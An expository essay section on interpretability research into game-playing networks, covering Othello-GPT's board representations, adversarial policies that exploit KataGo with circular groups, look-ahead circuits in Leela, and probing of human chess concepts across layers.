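A probe can miss a concept if the concept is described wrongly, as may have happened with Stockfish's formula for king safety. The clearest case is Othello-GPT, a small language model that Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained for *Emergent World Representations*. In Othello, players place black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board, and a move turns over any opposing discs that it traps in a line between two of the player's own. Othello-GPT is not a superhuman player. The version in the main experiments was trained only to predict a legal next move from the earlier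 moves, using 20 million games of random legal moves. It was not given the rules or shown a board.

The network's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time. To find out whether it kept track of the board, Li and colleagues trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time, not much better than the 27% error on an untrained network. Small nonlinear probes, with one intermediate layer, reduced the error to 1.7%. These more powerful probes might have worked out the board themselves instead of reading it from the network, but the same kind of probe was still wrong over 25% of the time on the untrained network. The information therefore came from training, although the network apparently didn't store it in a linear form.

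Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, changed only the labels, replacing "black" and "white" with "mine" for discs belonging to the player whose turn it was and "yours" for the opponent's. In their tests, a linear probe reached at most 75% accuracy with the black and white labels and 99.6% with "mine" and "yours".

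The reason is simple arithmetic. Let $m$ be 1 if a disc belongs to the player to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let $s$ be 1 if Black is to move and −1 if White is. The disc's colour, with 1 for black and −1 for white, is then

$$\text{colour} = m \times s .$$

Suppose the network stores $m$ and $s$ along separate directions. A linear probe can read either, but no weighted sum of $m$ and $s$ equals their product. A nonlinear probe can multiply them, which explains why it could recover the colours. Since the two players follow the same rules, a network that predicts legal moves needs to represent whether a disc belongs to the player to move, but not its colour.

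Interventions confirmed that the model uses this representation. Li and colleagues adjusted the activations step by step until their nonlinear probe reported a different colour for one square. They then compared the model's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board and found an average of 0.12 errors, against 2.68 without the intervention. On boards that no legal game could reach, the average was 0.06, against 2.59. Nanda and colleagues got the same effect by adding a multiple of the "mine" or "yours" vector to the activations, with an average of 0.10 errors, against 2.72. When they used the "empty" vector to erase a disc, the average fell to 0.02.

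*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) independently found the same linear representation, with probe accuracy rising from 90.8% in the first layer to 99.5% in the later ones. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello and concluded that all seven learn the board layout and represent it similarly.

Even this well-supported concept does not fully explain the model's moves. From about the middle of the game, the model often had the correct moves in an earlier layer than the complete board, although Nanda and colleagues had expected it to work out the board first. Changing the board representation still changed the predictions there, with 0.11 errors against 1.99. Nanda and colleagues suspect that the model has several ways of finding legal moves, including using the board. A network can therefore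 use a concept and still get some of its correct answers from a simpler shortcut.

Nanda and colleagues also warn of "projecting our preconceptions" onto a network. Black and white seemed the obvious way to describe an Othello board, and researchers found that it was the wrong one only by trying another. King safety can be defined in far more ways, which makes it easier to miss the definition that fits the network.

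### Changing one concept without changing others

Othello suits interventions because a researcher can change the owner of one disc without changing the other 63 squares, and the rules then determine exactly which moves should become legal or illegal. A chess concept such as king safety can't be changed on its own, because it depends on where the pieces are. Moving a pawn in front of the king, for example, also changes mobility, space and pawn structure. The rules of chess also don't determine how a network's moves should change when the king becomes safer.

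The same entanglement affects concept vectors. In ordinary positions, a side with an exposed king tends to face more threats and have a worse overall score, so a vector fitted to king safety may partly point towards those other concepts. If adding the vector makes a network play a defensive move, the cause may be the change in king safety or the change in threats. Researchers who amplify concept vectors in AlphaZero or alter activations in Leela can reduce this ambiguity by measuring whether probes for other concepts also shift, comparing the effect with that of random vectors of the same size, and predicting a specific change in the output in advance. These checks do not remove the ambiguity, because they cover only the concepts that someone thought to measure.

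In one Othello experiment, Nanda and colleagues found a vector for discs that the latest move had turned over. When they subtracted this vector, the model tended to predict moves as if the disc had not turned, with 0.49 errors on average, compared with 1.69 without the subtraction. The model may use "just turned over" as a concept of its own, or the subtraction may have worked by changing how the model represents who owns the disc. The vectors for the two concepts may overlap, because a disc that has just turned over always belongs to the player who made the move.

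An intervention that has no effect also proves little. When Li and colleagues changed the model's representation of a disc in a single layer, the next layer tended to restore the original, because it still received earlier, unaltered information. The model's predictions responded reliably only when they repeated the change over several layers. A researcher who altered only one layer might wrongly conclude that the model did not use its representation of the board.

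Another approach is to change the position rather than the activations. Two positions that differ by a single stone can isolate a concept if the stone changes little else. One example involves a concept that almost every Go beginner learns.

### KataGo and circular groups

In Go, connected stones of the same colour form a group, and the empty points next to it are its liberties. A player captures a group by occupying its last liberty. Expert programs have to judge which groups are in danger, and KataGo does this well enough to beat any human player in normal games.

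*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes an adversary, an opponent trained solely to exploit KataGo. The adversary played against a fixed copy of KataGo and could run KataGo's network on any position, but had no access to the network's parameters. It learned to lure KataGo into building a large ring of stones around a smaller group, and then to capture the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

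The adversary still won most games when KataGo used search. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions, or visits, per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best humans. With KataGo at 10 million visits per move, the adversary won 72% of 50 games. The adversary itself loses to amateurs. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the strategy from its games and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in over 90% of their games without computer help. He and others have since beaten several other leading Go programs in the same way.

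KataGo's developer, David Wu, proposed an explanation in the discussion of the essay *There Are Probably No Superhuman Go AIs*. It starts from two ways of counting liberties. The correct count for a group $G$ is the number of different empty points next to its stones:

$$L(G) = \Big|\bigcup_{s \in G} N(s)\Big| ,$$

where $N(s)$ is the set of empty points next to stone $s$. KataGo's network at the time was convolutional, which means that each layer mainly combines information from neighbouring points. In such a network it is easier to pass partial counts from stone to stone. Each stone adds its own liberties to the total it has received from one side and passes the sum on to the other:

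$$m_{s \to t} = |N(s)| + \sum_{u \neq t} m_{u \to s} ,$$

where $m_{s \to t}$ is the count that stone $s$ passes to its neighbour $t$, and $u$ stands for the other stones connected to $s$.

Suppose twelve stones form a line and each has one liberty of its own. The counts stop at the ends of the line, and every stone gets the correct total of 12. If the stones form a ring, the counts keep circulating. After ten steps, each stone has received a count of 10 from each side and adds its own liberty, for a total of 21 instead of 12. The group therefore looks safe when it is not.

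The essay objected that this could not be the full explanation, because KataGo solves simpler problems involving liberties inside a group. Wu answered that KataGo's success on those problems supports his theory, since the errors appear only when there is a large ring. When he edited positions to break the ring but kept the inner group surrounded, the misjudgement disappeared. He was over 70% confident that the general idea is right, but noted that he had no direct evidence of the algorithm inside the network.

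If he is right, probing on ordinary positions could not have revealed the difference. Wu estimates that large rings in danger of capture occur in fewer than 0.1% of games. A test set with one position from each of 30,000 games would have fewer than 30 from games with such a ring, so a probe for liberties would score almost the same whichever count the network used. An intervention might even confirm that the network uses the count the probe finds, but that count would still not be the concept people mean.

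The human concept is also somewhat imprecise. In a comment on *Inside the Mind of a Superhuman Go Model*, Wu noted that experts care about a loosely defined notion of "fighting liberties", which makes it less surprising that a network would learn a collection of rules of thumb. But KataGo, unlike people, fails to apply the notion correctly to rings.

Wang and colleagues compared the network's activations on two positions that differed by a single stone, so that the ring was complete in one and open in the other. The activations were similar up to layer 25, but in layer 26 a few channels (sets of activations with one value for each point of the board) differed sharply. Later training against the attack changed the same channels. The activations therefore respond to the ring, even though the network's evaluation is wrong. This seems to conflict with a conclusion in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially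 Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) that Go programs "fail to represent" circular shapes. Repeated defeats show that the programs do not use the shape correctly, but not that it is absent from their activations.

### Attempts to repair KataGo

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions with circular groups, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but each time researchers trained it further against the repaired network, it found a new version of the attack. As further defences, Tseng and colleagues alternated nine rounds of training between attacker and defender, and trained a new Go program with a vision transformer, a type of network in which distant points can exchange information directly.

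| Defender | Visits per move | Win rate of a newly trained circular attack |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023, trained on circular positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023, more of the same training | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same December 2023 network | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024, with positions from later attacks added | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
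| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The 27% figure comes from *Adversarial policies in Go*, the website that accompanies the research. The rows are not a strict ranking, because the attackers had different amounts of training. The defences increased the compute needed for an attack, and a defended network usually beat any attack it had trained against. What it learned did not carry over well to new versions of the attack, which differed in the size of the ring or the shape of the group inside it. These differences hardly matter to a human player, because the same rule about liberties covers them all.

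This pattern resembles what the philosopher David Freeborn calls fractured understanding. In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, Freeborn (2026) argues that neural networks often capture real regularities, but in fragments that are each reliable only locally, and with internal variables that do not match the domain's natural variables. A probe fitted only to positions that one fragment covers would not reveal the others.

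Wu's explanation depends partly on the network passing counts between neighbours. A vision transformer doesn't need to do this, so its defeats weaken that part of the explanation. Large rings are rare in self-play, which could still help explain the defeats of both types of network. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play itself is the cause, because a system that only plays against copies of itself is unlikely to explore positions that all the copies misjudge.

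KataGo's design has since changed. According to its training log, the main training run switched in August 2026 to transformer networks, which are stronger and more efficient than all earlier models. The log contains no results on circular groups. Greater strength in normal games is not evidence that the weakness has been fixed, since KataGo was already far stronger than any human when the attack first succeeded.

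## How much of a chess network's computation can people follow?

People can follow parts of the computation behind some of Leela's moves, mostly in tactical positions with a single winning move. A concept such as king safety describes a position, not the steps used to choose a move. To follow the computation, a person has to know what each step does and what it passes on to the next.

### How Leela's networks handle squares

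Leela's recent networks are transformers that keep a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares. Each of their 15 layers has an attention block, which moves information between squares, followed by a feed-forward block, which processes each square's activations separately. The attention block contains a few dozen attention heads. Each head gives every pair of squares a weight and copies information from one square to the other in proportion to that weight, so it has 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights in any position.

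After the last layer, the network scores each move using the activations of just two squares, the one the piece leaves and the one it lands on (the target square). If the network represents a future move, that information may well be on the move's two squares, so they are a reasonable place to search for look-ahead.

### Three tests for look-ahead

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* tests this idea on a Leela network with about 100 million parameters. To find positions that are hard to solve without looking ahead, the researchers started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles and removed those that a much smaller network could solve and those that Leela got wrong. They also required the opponent's reply to be easy to predict, which left about 22,500 puzzles. In one of them, White sacrifices a knight on g6, a pawn has to capture it, and a rook then gives checkmate on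 h4. The researchers count each player's turn as one move, so the rook's move is the third.

Their first test is activation patching, which copies activations from one run of the network into another. They change one detail of a puzzle, for example by adding a pawn, so that the winning move no longer works. They then run the network on the original puzzle but replace the activations of one square in one layer with those from the altered version. If the probability of the winning move falls, that square held information the network needed. They measure the fall in log odds. For a probability $p$,

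$$\text{log odds} = \ln\frac{p}{1-p} .$$

Replacing the activations of the third move's target square (h4 in the example) in layer 10 reduced the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to take a probability from 50% to 13%. By comparison, replacing the activations of the most influential other square in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the first move's target square, reduced the log odds by only 0.55 on average.

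The altered square has the largest effect in early layers, and the first move's target square has the largest effect in late layers. Information about the third move must therefore travel from h4 to g6 between those layers. An attention head called L12H12 seems to carry much of it. For the second test, the researchers zeroed the single weight in this head that links the third move's target square to the first move's. The log odds fell by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles, enough to take a probability from 50% to 18%. Removing the head's other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect. The drop is large for one of the network's about 1.5 million attention weights, although it was smaller in most puzzles.

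Other heads seem to compute what a piece would do after its future move. Among 360 heads, the researchers found 78 whose weights follow the moves of a knight, bishop or rook. They then blocked the information leaving the third move's target square, but only in the heads for the type of piece making that move. This lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles with longer solutions. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect.

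The third test uses a probe that scores pairs of squares. Let $t_1$ be the target square of the first move and $h_y$ the activations of square $y$. The probe estimates the probability that the third move lands on $y$ as

$$\Pr(t_3 = y) = \mathrm{softmax}_y\left(h_y^\top U^\top V\, h_{t_1}\right),$$

where the fitting procedure chooses the matrices $U$ and $V$, and softmax turns the 64 scores into probabilities. After layer 12, the probe found the correct square in 92% of the puzzles. The same kind of probe reached only 15% on a network with random parameters.

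Together with the interventions, this shows that the third move is decodable and causally used, at least in these puzzles. But the way the puzzles were selected favours this result. In 83% of them, compared with 47% before the filtering, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. The effects are generally much weaker in the remaining puzzles, where removing L12H12's other weights does more damage than removing the link between the two target squares.

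The target square of the opponent's reply has no comparable effect, which is also odd, since a person would have to work out the reply before finding the rook's move. The researchers suggest that the replies may be too obvious in these puzzles, or that hiding the best reply doesn't make the first move look any worse. They can show that information about h4 reaches g6, but they can't show how the network picked out h4, and they don't claim to know the algorithm.

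### Longer lines and alternative moves

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* extends these tests to the fifth and seventh moves, which are the player's third and fourth turns. It sorts puzzles by which moves land on the same square. In a 112 puzzle, for instance, the first two moves land on the same square and the third lands on a different one.

The results depend heavily on the type of puzzle. Patching the fifth move's target square has a strong effect in 11223 puzzles but hardly any in 11233 puzzles. For the seventh move, the probe's accuracy is low, though better than on a random network. The head L12H12 also appears to carry information back from the fifth move. It responds to certain arrangements of target squares, whether early or late in the line. It matters most when the line ends in checkmate, while L12H17 is more active in other lines.

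The original tests covered only one line of play per puzzle. The later study tested whether the network also represents alternatives, using 609 positions with two good first moves, each with a probability of about one half. Patching the third move's target square in one line often raised the probability of the other line's first move, so later moves in both lines seem to influence the choice between them.

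The study leaves open whether this is planning or sophisticated pattern matching. A network that plans would work out the rook's move from the position after the pawn captures the knight, while one that matches patterns might have learned that a knight sacrifice on g6 often goes with a rook that can reach h4, and mark both squares without working out the move. Either network could pass all these tests. L12H12's similar behaviour at different depths suggests a general procedure, but a broad pattern detector could behave the same way. The difference matters for legibility because someone who knew the procedure could predict the network's moves in unfamiliar positions, whereas a list of patterns would help only when one of them occurred.

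### Splitting the network into sparse features

The look-ahead studies started from a hypothesis and searched for evidence of it. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* instead breaks the whole of BT4, a newer Leela network, into small parts and looks for the ones that produced a given move.

Single units of a network, called neurons, are hard to interpret because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The researchers therefore trained a substitute for each block that has many more units but uses only a few of them at a time. For a feed-forward block, the substitute takes a square's activations $x$ and computes

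$$z = \text{Top-}K(W_E x + b_E), \qquad \hat y = W_D z + b_D .$$

The matrix $W_E$ turns the square's 1,024 activations into 16,384 numbers. Top-$K$ keeps the 30 largest and sets the rest to zero. Each of the 16,384 units is a sparse feature, and its value in $z$ measures how active it is. The matrix $W_D$ combines the active features into $\hat y$, and training brings $\hat y$ as close as possible to the block's real output.

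For an attention block, the substitute consists of 16,384 very small attention heads, each passing a single number between squares. These attention features also show which square the information came from. With two blocks in each of 15 layers, the network has 491,520 features in total.

The substitutes reproduce at least 60% of the variance in each block's output, with the lowest figures for attention blocks in the middle layers. Any explanation in terms of features therefore leaves out up to 40% of the variance in some blocks, and the missing part could affect the choice of move more or less than its size suggests.

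Three chess players, with ratings from just over 1000 to over 2100, scored how consistent each unit's activations were on a scale from 1 to 5. Feed-forward features averaged 4.15, attention features 3.73 and ordinary neurons 2.05. Attention features might have scored higher if the players had seen the squares the information came from. So the method produces units that make more sense to people than neurons do. But a high score only means that the positions where a unit is active have something visible in common. The players also rated the complexity of the two kinds of feature at just 2.25 and 2.54, so most of what they recognised was fairly simple.

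The researchers then tested verbal descriptions of 21 features against written rules. Precision is the share of a feature's active squares that match the description, and recall is the share of matching squares where the feature is active.

| Description of the feature | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| An opponent's knight | 100% | 100% |
| An opponent's piece that a pawn can capture | 97.0% | 86.6% |
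| A square that the player's knight can reach | 100% | 61.3% |
| A square that an opponent's rook covers along its rank | 99.3% | 23.8% |
| A check that costs the player a rook or queen | 71.5% | 11.6% |
| A square where the opponent's queen threatens mate in one | 67.0% | 10.0% |
| The square that the chosen piece leaves | 88.0% | 1.7% |

The descriptions work best for the simplest features. Recall is below 50% for 10 of the 21, including most of the tactical ones. One feature, with a precision of 67% and a recall of 10%, is related to mating threats by the queen, but it is inactive for nine out of ten such threats, and about a third of its activations occur without one. The researchers attribute this to the network dividing the idea more finely than the description does. If so, people know the feature's general subject but not the distinction it makes. The 21 features were also chosen from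 interpretable ones, so we can't tell from them how many of the other features people could describe.

### Tracing a single move

To find out which features produced a move, the researchers subtract one feature's contribution at a time from the activations, let the network finish its computation, and record the change in the move's probability. They keep the most influential features, 200 in their main example, and link two of them if removing the earlier one changes the later one's activation by more than 10%. They call the features and the links between them a reasoning pathway.

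In the main example, White can give checkmate at once by capturing a pawn on h7 with the queen. BT4 gives this move a probability of only 28.8%, compared with 35.8% for a pawn capture on g7 and 26.1% for a queen capture on d7. The position is an exception, since BT4 solves 99.6% of mate-in-one puzzles without search.

The queen's capture is mate partly because a white bishop on d3 protects h7. Three attention features carry this information from d3 to h7. Removing their contribution reduced the move's probability only from 28.8% to 23.4%, even though the mate depends on this information. The researchers suggest that similar features in different layers compensate for one another. When they subtracted twice the features' contribution to counter this, the probability fell to 0.7%. This is weaker evidence because it pushes the activations beyond where removing the features would leave them.

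The mate also works because a black knight on g7 blocks Black's rook on f7 from defending h7. One feature marks the squares that the rook covers, and it is active on g7 but not on h7. When the researchers copied its activation to h7, as if the rook defended that square too, the probability of the mating move fell to 9.3%. This is the best evidence in the example that a person has correctly understood a step, because changing one specific fact in the network's representation shifted the output in the direction that chess logic requires.

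Their explanation of why BT4 hesitates is less well supported. Removing White's pawn on g2 from the board raised the probability of mate to 91.7%, and removing the feature that detects this pawn raised it to 90.6%, so the hesitation clearly depends on the pawn. According to the researchers, the pawn makes White's queen and king look safe, which biases the network towards cautious moves. This is plausible, but when they tested two steps in the explanation, by altering a feature for queen exchanges and another for threats from rooks and queens, the probabilities changed by less than four percentage points.

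The same method supports two of the look-ahead findings. In a mate in two with a knight sacrifice on g6 and a rook on h4, features for the rook's attack are active on h4, and later features pass this information back to g6. The most influential features for the two most likely moves in a position overlap by only about 7% on average, which suggests that the network evaluates competing moves largely separately.

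### Forgotten puzzles

Correctly explaining how the network finds a move does not show that it will play that move. Sandmann and colleagues took the Leela network used in the original look-ahead tests and worked out what it would play if it stopped after each layer. They set the contributions of all later layers to zero and passed the activations to the part of the network that computes move probabilities. The resulting policies played a tournament against each other and also played other programs on Lichess.

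| Policy read out after | Tournament Elo | Lichess rapid rating |
|---|---|---|
| Input, before any layer | 351 | 492 |
| Layer 0 | 609 | 617 |
| Layer 5 | 993 | 871 |
| Layer 10 | 1082 | 1008 |
| Layer 11 | 1117 | 1072 |
| Layer 12 | 1356 | 1324 |
| Layer 13 | 1670 | 1637 |
| Layer 14 (full network) | 2268 | 2237 |

About half the total gain in tournament Elo comes from the last two layers. But the earlier layers may prepare information in a form that only later layers can turn into a move, in which case this method would underestimate their contribution.

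The policies at different layers are often easy to recognise as simple chess habits. In one puzzle, the top-ranked move is a queen move at the input and a capture in the early layers. The winning knight sacrifice ranks first after layer 6, falls behind a queen check and later a quiet rook move, and ranks first again in the final output.

Sandmann and colleagues call a puzzle forgotten when its solution is the top move after some intermediate layer but the full network plays something else. They found 8,648 such puzzles with filters similar to those of the original look-ahead study, compared with 23,601 that the network solved. In 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, the solution involves a sacrifice, and in 68.3% the network plays a quiet move instead. Nearly half of the solutions end in checkmate. Other Leela networks also show a gap between what some layer solves and what the full network solves.

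The earlier layers may have found these moves by luck or by simple rules, without any look-ahead. To test this, Sandmann and colleagues repeated the three tests on the forgotten puzzles. Patching the third move's target square again had an unusually large effect, and the probe identified that square with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles.

They also checked how often the intermediate solution depends on look-ahead. Among the forgotten puzzles that showed signs of look-ahead and had the right move ranked first just before the last layer, cutting the link in L12H12 displaced that move in 29.9% of cases. Also cutting a similar link in a second head raised this to 44.4%. These are minimum figures because the information may travel by other routes, so look-ahead may have been necessary in the other cases too.

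### Why the network drops the solution

Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the late layers favour safe play. They measured each layer's preference for a concept $c$ as the average change in $c$ that its moves would bring about:

$$\Delta c_\ell = \sum_m \pi_\ell(m)\,\big[c(s_m) - c(s)\big] .$$

Here $\pi_\ell(m)$ is the probability of move $m$ in the policy after layer $\ell$, $s$ is the current position and $s_m$ is the position after $m$. The concepts came from Stockfish 8. Early and middle layers favoured moves that create threats and expose the opponent's king. Later layers gave more weight to protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

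To test whether this shift causes the forgetting, they used steering, which here meant changing the activations in the direction that reduces the weight the network gives to a safety concept. They calculated the direction from ordinary games, not puzzles. The most effective version reduced the weight on the opponent's threats in layer 13, just before the final layer. With this change, the network solved 71.7% of the 8,648 forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it solved 519 that it had previously missed and missed 129 that it had previously solved, raising the share of correct solutions from 88.6% to about 92.4%.

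Random changes of the same size helped much less, so the direction matters. But the puzzles reward risk, and any change that made the network more aggressive might improve its score. With steering, the network also solved 34.4% of the general puzzles that no layer had solved before, so steering does more than restore solutions the network had dropped. Sandmann and colleagues call the preference for safety a primary cause, which the evidence supports, but they do not explain how the last layers implement it. In 63.4% of the forgotten puzzles, the solution still ranks first after the last attention block, so the final feed-forward block must remove it.

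The last layer adds about 600 Elo points in the tournament, so the preference for safety is not a defect in general. A faulty training target does not explain it either. Sandmann and colleagues ran Leela's self-play search on the forgotten puzzles, and the correct move received 93.1% of the visits on average. The network would have learned the right answer if such positions had come up in training, but they are probably too rare. With enough search, the full engine finds the solution anyway. Someone who studies only the network could therefore wrongly expect it to play the solution that its middle layers contain, or mistake its cautious move for the engine's.

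### A less selective sample of features

Examples that researchers choose for their clarity make a network look more legible than it is. Monroe and colleagues partly avoided this problem in their study of Maia-3, a network with a design like that of recent Leela networks. Maia-3 was trained to predict the moves of human players on Lichess, not to play better than people, so researchers can learn little about superhuman knowledge from its features. But the study shows how many features people can describe when nobody picks the clearest ones.

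Researchers trained sparse features on two of Maia-3's eight layers and described the first 20 from each. The features are in arbitrary order, so these 40 are close to a random sample. Most of the descriptions are specific, such as an enemy knight pinned by the player's bishop or an enemy king in danger of mate on the back rank. At least six of the features are labeled "Not interpretable", and a few other descriptions combine unrelated things, such as a rook in the corner or a possible advance by a central pawn.

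This success rate is high but probably an upper estimate. Monroe and colleagues chose the two layers partly because early checks suggested they were the most interpretable, and they based the descriptions on the positions where each feature was most active. The low recall of many Leela features shows that a description can fit selected examples and still miss most of the cases it should cover. Monroe and colleagues call the results preliminary.

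### The unexplained share

No study has measured what share of Leela's computation people can explain, and the answer depends on what is counted. The 78 piece-movement heads make up more than a fifth of the attention heads in the older network, but they are only partly explained. The researchers who found them expect them to have other functions too, and recognising a head's pattern of weights does not explain what information it carries.

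Counting features gives a much smaller share. In BT4, fewer than one in 20,000 features have tested descriptions (21 in total). Any one position produces 57,600 activations, because 30 features of each type are active on each of the 64 squares in each of the 15 layers. The main example's pathway keeps 200 of these, or about 0.3%, and the explanation of the mating move uses only a fraction of the 200. A few features may have much of the effect on the network's output, so the explained share of the computation could be larger than these figures, but it is still a small part of what the network does, even in that one position.

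Extending the explanations to the whole network would require describing hundreds of thousands of features. The BT4 study reported in April 2026 that language models still struggled to write reliable descriptions. People also had difficulty interpreting some features, possibly because of errors in the substitute blocks, the complexity of the features, or the limits of what people can recognise on a chessboard.

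Most of the explained decisions are also forced wins, which suit these methods because the correct continuation is known and a researcher can check whether the network represents it. Researchers can't make that check in quiet positions, where a plan may take 20 moves to produce a result. In the BT4 study's most difficult example, only a knight sacrifice on e5 keeps White's advantage, and the network gives it the highest probability, 42.7%. The pathway includes reasons that a strong player would recognise, such as opening a file for a rook and preparing a queen check on f7, but according to the researchers it does not explicitly represent how the knights coordinate on c3.

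## Do human concepts fade in deeper layers and stronger players?

Some human concepts become harder to decode in the last layers of some chess networks, but no one has shown that human concepts fade as players get stronger. Concepts might fade with depth, between the early and late layers of one network; with training, as a network improves; or with strength, so that a probe finds less in a strong engine than in a weak one. These three claims are easily confused, but only the last would mean that better players are harder to read.

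### Six concepts in one network

The main argument for fading comes from *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, in which Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) probed the 270-million-parameter network of Ruoss and colleagues. The network takes in a position as a series of tokens (units of input), followed by one token for a possible move, and predicts how likely that move is to win. It learned to make these predictions from Stockfish 16 rather than through self-play.

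Lomasov and colleagues took examples of six concepts from the Strategic Test Suite, a set of 1,500 positions that experts chose and labelled by strategic theme. One of the concepts was the knight outpost, where a pawn protects a knight deep in the opponent's position. To test whether the network recognises a concept when it can't rely on memorised openings, they also used Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting squares. Players rated above 2200 labelled 240 positions from high-level Chess960 games, 40 for each concept.

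The team recorded the network's activations for its chosen move in layers 2, 5, 10 and 15, and fitted three kinds of probe. Two of them read only the move token's 1,024 activations, $r$. The concept-vector method looks for a direction $v$ along which positions with the concept ($r^+$) score higher than positions without it ($r^-$), by minimising

$$\lambda\|v\|_1 + \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\max\left(0,\; v^\top r_i^- - v^\top r_i^+\right)$$

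over $B$ pairs of positions. Logistic regression is the linear probe for yes-or-no concepts that McGrath and colleagues used. The third probe is a small neural network that reads the activations of all the tokens.

The table gives each probe's accuracy in percent, apparently in its best layer. Guessing would score 50.

| Concept | Concept vector, standard chess | Same, tested on Chess960 | Concept vector, Chess960 only | Logistic regression, standard chess | Neural probe, standard chess |
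|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pawn play in the centre | 86 | 75 | 76 | 82 | 67 |
| Advance of the f, g or h pawns | 85 | 76 | 69 | 77 | 65 |
| Knight outposts | 84 | 72 | 72 | 80 | 62 |
| Advance of the a, b or c pawns | 83 | 77 | 74 | 77 | 63 |
| Open files and diagonals | 78 | 71 | 66 | 73 | 60 |
| Centre control | 77 | 73 | 75 | 71 | 57 |

Accuracy was highest in the early layers and declined for all three probes, typically to between 50% and 65% by layer 15. Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the representations that win games diverge from human thinking, and that systems optimised for performance develop "increasingly alien intelligence". They take the lower scores on Chess960 as a sign that the network memorised patterns instead of learning the concepts.

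### Depth is not strength

The conclusion about performance goes beyond the experiment, which examined only one network of fixed strength. The network's layers are stages of one calculation, and the last layers may discard a concept that the network has already used. McGrath and colleagues suggested this to explain why some concepts fade in AlphaZero's later layers.

When researchers read moves directly from a network's layers, the early layers play worse. But in the Leela network that Sandmann and colleagues tested, strength levelled off in the middle layers before rising again, whereas Lomasov and colleagues describe a smooth decline in concept accuracy across layers on standard chess. If added strength caused the fading, accuracy should fall more slowly where strength levels off. This comparison is only suggestive because the two studies used different networks.

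The position of layer 15 also matters because it is close to the network's output. Lomasov and colleagues say the network has 18 layers, but Ruoss and colleagues, who built it, say it has 16, which makes layer 15 the last or next to last. At that point the network is about to turn the move token's activations into an estimate of the move's chance of winning, so a separate record of why the move is good is of little further use.

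The early layers may also score highly because the chosen move alone can reveal some concepts, without any understanding of the position. The move token at first contains only the chosen move, and the layers then add information about the position. If the network chooses to advance the b-pawn, a probe could predict the theme "advance of the a, b or c pawns" from the move alone. The concept vectors' scores fit this explanation. They are highest for the three pawn themes and knight outposts, which a single move can reveal, and lowest for open lines and centre control. A probe given only the move would test this, but the study did not include one.

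It also lacks an untrained network as a baseline. *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024) shows why one is needed. In that study, linear probes predicted players' skill from the activations of a language model trained on chess games. Probes fitted to randomised networks became more accurate in deeper layers, although those networks had learned nothing. A trend across layers can therefore come from the network's structure alone.

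### Too few examples

McGrath and colleagues had more than 50,000 positions to fit each AlphaZero probe. The Strategic Test Suite has only 1,500 positions in total, and a probe with 1,024 weights can easily fit accidental patterns in so few. The problem is worse if a concept makes up a smaller part of the activations in late layers, because a probe then needs more examples to find it. A lack of data may therefore explain some of the decline.

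The neural probe's results point the same way. Its formula is

$$S(R) = \sigma\left(v_2^\top\,\mathrm{ReLU}(R^\top v_1 + b_1) + b_2\right),$$

where $R$ holds the activations of all the tokens, $\sigma$ turns a number into a probability and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose $v_1$ puts all its weight on the move token and $b_1$ is large enough that no number is negative. The formula then reduces to logistic regression on the move token. The neural probe could therefore match the logistic probe on every concept, yet it scored 12 to 17 points lower on standard chess. Lomasov and colleagues suggest that information spread over all the tokens becomes increasingly alien in its organisation, but that can't explain why the probe did worse than a simpler one it could have imitated. The fault must lie in the fitting, either because there were too few examples or because the penalty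 on large weights or the training procedure held the probe back.

The labels may also introduce errors. Each records the theme that a position illustrates, so a position chosen for its open file may also have an unlabeled knight outpost. If that position were used as an example of one without an outpost, a probe that correctly detected the outpost would be marked wrong.

### The drop on Chess960

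The probes fitted to standard chess scored lower on Chess960 for all six concepts, which is evidence that they do not fully generalise. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* reports a drop of 10–20% in its summary, but its detailed results show drops of 1 to 12 percentage points, with an average of about 8. These figures are also imprecise because there were only 40 positions per concept. If a probe recognised 30 of the 40, the 95% margin of error would be about 13 percentage points either way.

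The network learned from ordinary games and plays Chess960 much worse than standard chess, so its activations may well be less orderly in Chess960. The probes were also trained on standard positions, so they may have relied on features that accompany an outpost in standard chess but not in Chess960. In that case, the network could represent outposts correctly while the probes fail to detect them.

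For three of the six concepts, concept vectors fitted only to Chess960 positions did even worse than those fitted to standard chess. Lomasov and colleagues suggest that the network finds Chess960 positions inherently harder to interpret. A simpler explanation is that the Chess960 vectors were fitted with only 32 examples of each concept, after a fifth of the positions were held back for testing each time.

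### Evidence from other networks

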